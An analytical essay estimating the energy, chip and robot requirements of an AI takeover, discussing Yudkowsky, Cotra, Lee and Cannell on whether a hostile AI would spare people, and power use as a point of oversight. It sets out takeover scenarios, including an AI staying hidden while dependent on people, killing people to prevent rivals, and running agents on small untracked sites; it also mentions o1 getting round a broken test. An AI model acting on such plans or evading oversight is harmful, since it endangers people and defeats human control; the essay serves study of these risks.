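Horses lost their work even though they became cheaper to keep and to buy. The extra land lowered crop prices, which made feed cheaper, and by 1925 the price of an adult horse, after inflation, was less than half its 1915 level. Both changes helped horses compete, and in 1940 four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

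But prices fell so low that an adult horse sold for less than it cost to raise a colt, and many breeders stopped breeding. Around 1931, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve in 1935, and their numbers fell below three million by 1960.

Horses in 1925 therefore still had a comparative advantage in some farm jobs. A fall in their price, in effect a pay cut, kept them employed, but their work did not earn enough to cover the cost of raising replacements. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* takes this as evidence that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment among people.

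### What people have that horses lacked

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) answers readers who cited horses as a counterexample to his claim that AI won't make human labour worthless. The economist Brian Albrecht makes a similar case in *You are not a horse*. He writes that horses had basically one job, so a tractor that could do that job could replace them. People do thousands of kinds of work and have often moved to new ones. This is a good reason to expect a slower decline, but it protects people less against an AI that can also learn the new jobs.

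Ownership is a more important difference. Horses were property, and their owners decided how many to breed and what the land should grow, whereas people own land, houses and shares and choose how many children to have. The land that feeds one person could instead generate about 41 kWh of solar electricity a day, so machines could outbid a tenant farmer for it, and the tenant could starve as land prices rose. A farmer who owned the land could lease it to a solar company, buy food with the rent, and get rich from the higher prices.

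In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people will probably become much better off even if their wages collapse, because they can also live on investments. Barnett had stressed in an earlier article that people with low wages need not go hungry, since they could also receive welfare or charity. The weakness in these arguments is that many people own little or nothing and would depend on others to share.

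Unlike horses, people also vote and buy things. Companies make bread because people pay for it, and governments can tax AI companies to support those who lose their jobs. But people without income can't buy anything, and an automated economy could use most of its output to build more machines, as in Binder's growth calculations. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that governments might listen less to citizens they no longer need.

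All these protections depend on someone enforcing property rights and laws. They apply to an AI that belongs to people or obeys courts, but not necessarily to one that has taken power.

### Trading or taking

Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger side takes what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes this objection in the institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In his example, two countries that make hot dogs and buns both save labour by trading, even though one is better at making both. He points out that this calculation holds only if both countries continue to exist. European settlers could have kept trading with Native Americans, but often gained more by taking their land.

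At Hausfather's figure of 600 Wh for a seven-hour job, a person who does eight hours of work that an AI agent could do saves the machines about 0.7 kWh. The land that grows the person's food could supply the machines with 41 kWh (own calculations). An AI whose only goal was electricity would gain about 60 times more by taking the land than by hiring the person, unless taking it met resistance or broke a rule the AI had to obey.

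Yudkowsky wrote mainly to answer people who think that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would leave Earth alone because there are so many resources elsewhere in the solar system. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but being rich gives him no reason to pay for something he doesn't want.

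Offering the AI something in return for sunlight wouldn't help much either. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77 when he can buy one for far less elsewhere. People would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something that the AI couldn't make more cheaply itself.

One objection is that an AI might be content with a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky replies that companies would see an unambitious AI as a commercial failure and build a more driven one. He adds that an easygoing AI might build an ambitious successor if that took the least effort. As an early sign of drive, he cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to attack a piece of software that failed to start. The model found a way to start it and obtained the answer. The test is good evidence of persistence on a task people had set, but weak evidence that an AI would want all the Sun's energy.

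A stronger objection is that an AI might care about people slightly. Rich people give money away, and Yudkowsky says his comparison isn't meant to deny this. An AI that devoted one billionth of its resources to people could spare twice the sunlight that Earth receives. Keeping people alive would take even less. By Yudkowsky's figure, human bodies use 800 gigawatts in total, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food as maize would take about 400 terawatts of sunlight, or about 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output (own calculations).

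Yudkowsky answers that there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than Arnault could ever pay for, so a random one is very unlikely to be the one that saves people. But an AI's goals wouldn't be random, because developers train their systems on human writing and try to make them care about people, though nobody can yet be sure how well this works. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about humanity would preserve it, even if the solar system were small, but he doesn't expect developers to succeed in building one with present methods. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can make an AI care about people, and the small sacrifice needed to spare Earth does little to settle it.

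Sparing people would also take up a much larger share of an AI's energy before it left Earth, when it would have only the energy available here. If crops cover about a tenth of the world's land, an AI that relied on solar panels on land would lose about a tenth of the power it could collect if it left farms alone. That share is some 200 million times Yudkowsky's fraction (own calculation). In *Eternity in Six Hours*, taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors would take about 31 years, so the AI might have to accept the larger loss for decades before the share became small.

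## What does energy change in a takeover?

An AI would have to gain control on Earth long before it could take Mercury apart. The energy needed to gain control depends on how much the AI has to build first. In some scenarios the existing data centres are enough. In others, robots and factories have to multiply, or machines replace people in the economy over many years.

### Takeover from existing data centres

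A system attempting a sudden takeover would probably run many copies at once, so the power each copy needs matters. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that measures this by replaying recorded coding sessions and adding agents until the chips respond too slowly. Nvidia reports that a megawatt of its GB300 chips supports 61,400 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, while a megawatt of its older H200 chips supports 2,600. That is about 16 watts per agent on the newer chips and 385 on the older ones (own calculation).

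Those figures cover only the chips and their memory. Multiplying by 2.5, the factor Epoch AI uses to account for the rest of the data centre, gives 41 and 960 watts per agent.

An agent that doesn't share its chips uses more energy for the same work. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly small model on coding tasks, one at a time, on a server with two chips. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, although the chips did almost nothing while the agent ran commands and tests. Each token the model wrote took 63 times as much energy as it did when the same server handled many people's requests at once. Cooling and power equipment would raise the total to about 1,700 watts, if they add the 20% that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes for the biggest cloud companies. A copy hiding on its own machine would therefore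 use energy inefficiently.

Couch estimated 1,300 Wh for his working day, which is about 130 watts per agent if his agents ran for a combined ten hours.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. This is consistent with Ostrovsky's "tens of gigawatts" for mid-2026. The table shows how many agents that much power could run, and how many people working 40 hours a week would work the same total hours (own calculations).

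| How the agent runs | Power per agent | Agents per gigawatt | Agents on 30 gigawatts | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing GB300 chips | 41 W | 25 million | 740 million | 3.1 billion |
| Couch's coding agents | 130 W | 7.7 million | 230 million | 970 million |
| Sharing H200 chips | 960 W | 1 million | 31 million | 130 million |
| Alone on a two-chip server | 1,700 W | 0.6 million | 18 million | 75 million |

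The world has more than three billion workers, of whom roughly one billion are knowledge workers, according to Milkweed's *Compute as People*. In the top row, the agents would work about as many hours as all of them. That estimate is too high for now because it assumes that all the chips are GB300s, and many are older.

A million agents sharing chips would draw between 41 and 960 megawatts, less than the first phase of Meta's 1.7-gigawatt site will use. So Habryka's suggestion that one power plant could be enough is plausible as far as electricity goes. The power stations and data centres already exist, so a sudden takeover would not have to wait for new ones.

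The number of chips the system controlled would matter more. Epoch AI found that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power. A system that escaped control at one company would therefore start with only part of the total, although OpenAI and Anthropic may take a much larger share over the next few years.

### Why headcount is not capability

The number of agents is a poor guide to what they could do together. The test that gave 41 watts is also easier than real work. Its requests average about 27,000 tokens, but in recordings of real coding agents the median request was 88,000 tokens, and one in ten exceeded 272,000 (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). Longer requests take up more of a chip's memory, so fewer agents fit on it.

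Even on the same hardware, the number of AI workers depends on what counts as one worker. Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in late 2025, when OpenAI's models wrote perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks about 240,000 tokens' worth of words in a working day, so by that measure OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens for software work that takes a person eight hours, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

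More copies also can't make up for a missing skill. A thousand people who can't read Russian are no better at translating a Russian letter than one of them. Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same tasks, and a takeover would involve many kinds of work besides programming.

Headcount can also understate what AI systems could do, because they can think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superhuman AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Each AI could also finish a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year in about a week (own calculation), which 50 million people couldn't do by working together.

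### Takeover after robots and factories multiply

An AI might instead wait until it had enough machines to overpower people physically or to run the economy without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, debate how long that would take. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot that can do what a person can to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

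Energy is a small part of that problem. If each robot drew 350 watts and used a tenth of a data-centre chip, 100 million robots would need about 49 gigawatts. That is close to the projected capacity of 93 large AI sites, which *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts at 50 gigawatts. Making the robots, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, would take as much energy as humanity uses in about eight hours (own calculations).

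Humanoid production is much further behind. Cotra puts current output at thousands or tens of thousands a year. If manufacturers started from 10,000 a year and doubled output annually, they would need about 13 years to build 100 million (own calculation). With present technology, energy payback and construction times allow about one doubling a year, so they would slow this scenario far more than they would slow a sudden takeover. Heat would not matter until machines used dozens of times as much energy as people do now.

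An expansion on this scale would also be hard to hide. Until the AI had robots that could build for it, it would need people to approve and build factories and power lines, and they would have years to notice.

### Gradual loss of control

People could gradually lose control to machines that do their jobs, without an army of robots. Suppose that, 250 days a year, one AI agent session did a day's work for each of the world's billion knowledge workers. If each session used 600 Wh, the median that Hausfather reported in The Climate Brink, the sessions would draw 17 gigawatts on average, a little over half of what the existing chips could use. Replacing two billion other workers with humanoid robots, at 8.5 kWh for each eight-hour job, would take about 490 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of the world's electricity (own calculations, assuming world production of 30,000 TWh a year).

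These figures are correct only if the machines succeed on the first attempt, which they often don't. If each office job took four attempts, the agents would need 68 gigawatts. That is still feasible, since Ostrovsky expects that AI data centres in the United States alone could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

Limited electricity supply could still slow a takeover. Morales reports that, according to the International Energy Agency, electricity production and grids are barely keeping up with demand from AI data centres. But slowing a takeover would not necessarily leave people in control.

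In this scenario people could also run short of energy, because they buy it in the same markets that supply the machines. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. The effect is disputed. Some observers blame flawed forecasts by the grid operator, and from 2020 to 2025 the states with the most data centres often had smaller price rises than average. Today's higher prices are far from causing people to lose influence, but they would be more serious if wages fell at the same time.

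### What machines still need from people

People live on food that farmers grow in almost every country, and their bodies repair themselves. A 70-kilogram person with 18% body fat carries enough fat to supply 100 watts for about eight weeks, though nobody could use all of it. To store enough energy to run for eight weeks, a 1-gigawatt data centre would need about 7 million tonnes of the batteries that robots use (own calculations). Grid batteries usually run down after a few hours.

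AI systems also depend on fuel deliveries, replacement parts for the grid, and new chips from a few factories. If people everywhere stopped running power stations, most AI systems would stop within days. Many people would die, because the food supply of rich countries depends on fuel and electricity, but farmers who work by hand would still have food.

An AI that killed everyone today would therefore destroy itself. This would no longer be true if an AI population became self-sufficient, which Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines as being able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips, build power stations, and cope with accidents and with the pollution from their own industry.

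Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because it is profitable. She thinks regulation and physical bottlenecks would delay this by at most a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills.

Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and thinks it will most likely take about 50. He expects repairs to be a major obstacle. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most employers, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but by the debate they still hadn't. He also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks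 remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge, since automating chip factories would be very profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading and by trial and error. She adds that highly capable AI might skip humanoids and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

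The two sides disagree mostly about how fast physical industry can change, and neither has direct evidence. Lee's delivery robots are a fair reason to expect slow change, but they came from a small company with thin profits. Chip makers have far more money and a stronger incentive to change quickly.

### How many people would an AI need?

An AI might need only some people long before it could do without people altogether. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She thinks this number matters because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough to support a takeover.

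Lee doubts that it will fall so far for a long time. Robots might do 99% of a job, but someone would still have to be at the mine in Chile, up the telephone pole or in the crawl space to do the rest. Because those places are spread around the world, the people would have to be too. But he thinks AI could direct a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them.

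Cotra and Lee would watch the same evidence over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids factories make, and how well general-purpose robots cope with small surprises. Lee would look especially at how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He cares most about humanoids because specialised machines usually still need a person to load, unload or fix them. Cotra would count any automation in mines, power stations and chip factories, and would like someone to map every human job that AI depends on and track how the number of those jobs changes.

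Xiaomi's 2026 factory trial gives some support to each of them. The robots made far fewer mistakes after a few months, but they did only one fixed task, and the result doesn't show how often they broke down or how long their joints would last.

### Would a hostile AI keep people alive?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argued that because people would stay useful as efficient robots, even an AI hostile to them would probably not want to kill them and would seek power covertly instead. His conclusion is more convincing than his reason for it.

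In the middle case of the warehouse comparison, using a person instead of a humanoid robot saves about 65 cents' worth of energy per eight-hour job, at 10 cents per kWh (own calculation). Counting the land that grows the person's food turns this saving into a loss. So a hostile AI would have little reason to spare people in order to save energy.

An AI would have much better reasons to keep people alive while it still depended on them. People have skilled hands, know how to run the equipment and already live where the work is. They could also cut the power to an AI that relied on their grid if it showed its hostility too early, so it might well stay hidden or persuade people to cooperate.

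But this protects only the people the AI needs. Tens of millions of workers is less than 1% of humanity, and even if each needed nine others to feed, treat and teach them, the total would be a few percent (own calculation). The protection would also fade as robots improved. Cannell himself expected that if AI did cause human extinction, it would probably do so by gradually outcompeting people, so a covert takeover would not guarantee safety.

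Other people who worry about AI point out that humans and the rest of the living world use energy and land that an AI could use for its own ends. If burning a forest yielded more energy than cutting it down took, an AI with no concern for the forest would gain by burning it, and it could still collect sunlight.

If all living things weigh 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and release about 10 megajoules per kilogram, roughly as much as damp wood, burning them would yield 5 × 10²² joules. That is about 80 years of humanity's present energy use, but the Earth absorbs as much from the Sun in five days. An AI could burn all living things only once, while it could keep collecting solar energy from the land. Solar panels on the tenth of the world's land that grows crops would yield about 130 terawatts at the Illinois rate, more than six times what people use today (own calculations).

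An AI in the middle of a takeover could manage on a few gigawatts, so neither source of energy would be worth much to it. Farmland would become attractive later, after the machines had filled the easier sites or if moving to deserts cost more than clearing farms. By then the AI might no longer need anybody's help.

An AI might also kill people for a reason unrelated to energy, to stop them from building a rival. People who had built one powerful AI might build another, and the first might find killing them easier than guarding against a rival indefinitely. But it could also prevent a rival by taking over the laboratories and chip factories, which it would need to control anyway. Its choice would depend partly on whether it valued human lives at all.

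So Cannell's argument and the argument about competition for land apply mostly to different periods. Dependence on people would discourage killing at first, but competition for land would encourage it later. The first period could last less than ten years if Cotra is right, while people would have decades to find better protection if Lee is right.

### Power as a point of oversight

The biggest AI systems are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* used satellite images and building permits to track 96 of the largest AI sites by November 2026. In September, the 86 sites it then covered held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI can often work out a site's power from the cooling equipment outside. The largest sites are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the most powerful in 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, will have the computing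 power of 1.4 million H100 chips, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024.

People can also refuse to host these sites. On 3 November 2026, US voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. A Gallup survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) found that 71% of US adults oppose building an AI data centre in their area. Opponents mostly cite bills, water and pollution, and few are trying to prevent a takeover. Still, the votes show that local people can stop a project that a rich company wants.

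Opposition has had limited effect so far. The same map shows 96 large AI sites operating or under construction and only eight projects that opponents have contested, blocked or cancelled. A developer that loses in one town can try another, and some avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines.

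Sites that nobody tracks could hold a lot of AI. If the 56% of computing outside Epoch AI's September count uses a proportional share of the 30 gigawatts, it draws about 17 gigawatts, enough to run 17 million to 400 million agents on shared chips (own calculation). The total is also growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

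Efficiency gains make the problem harder. A million agents would need 960 megawatts on H200 chips but 41 on GB300s. A 41-megawatt site is still large, but 10,000 agents on GB300s would need only 0.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building's supply could provide. Part of the efficiency gain may come from tuning, since Nvidia prepared the GB300 set-up itself and Artificial Analysis prepared the H200 one.

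One reader of *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argued that governments would eventually be unable to control superhuman AI if it could run on little power in somebody's basement, but would have some hope if it needed at least 10 kilowatts. Another replied that a single data-centre rack draws about 10 kilowatts, and that even a 1-megawatt system would fit in an industrial basement. The minimum power requirement would therefore have to be very high to help inspectors, and no known physical law sets one near that level.

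A rule based on power would also go out of date quickly. If the energy needed for a given level of AI performance fell as fast as its price, about 13-fold a year, a system that drew 1 gigawatt today would draw 1 megawatt in less than three years (own calculation). Energy use may fall more slowly than prices, but inspectors would still need to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would give them many more sites to watch.

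Training the largest models is easier to monitor than running them, because developers have used their efficiency gains to train bigger models. Ostrovsky expects that a leading training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the 7 gigawatts the largest US power plant can produce. Companies could spread such a run over several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable. Each site would then be less conspicuous, but together they would still need as much electricity as a large city.
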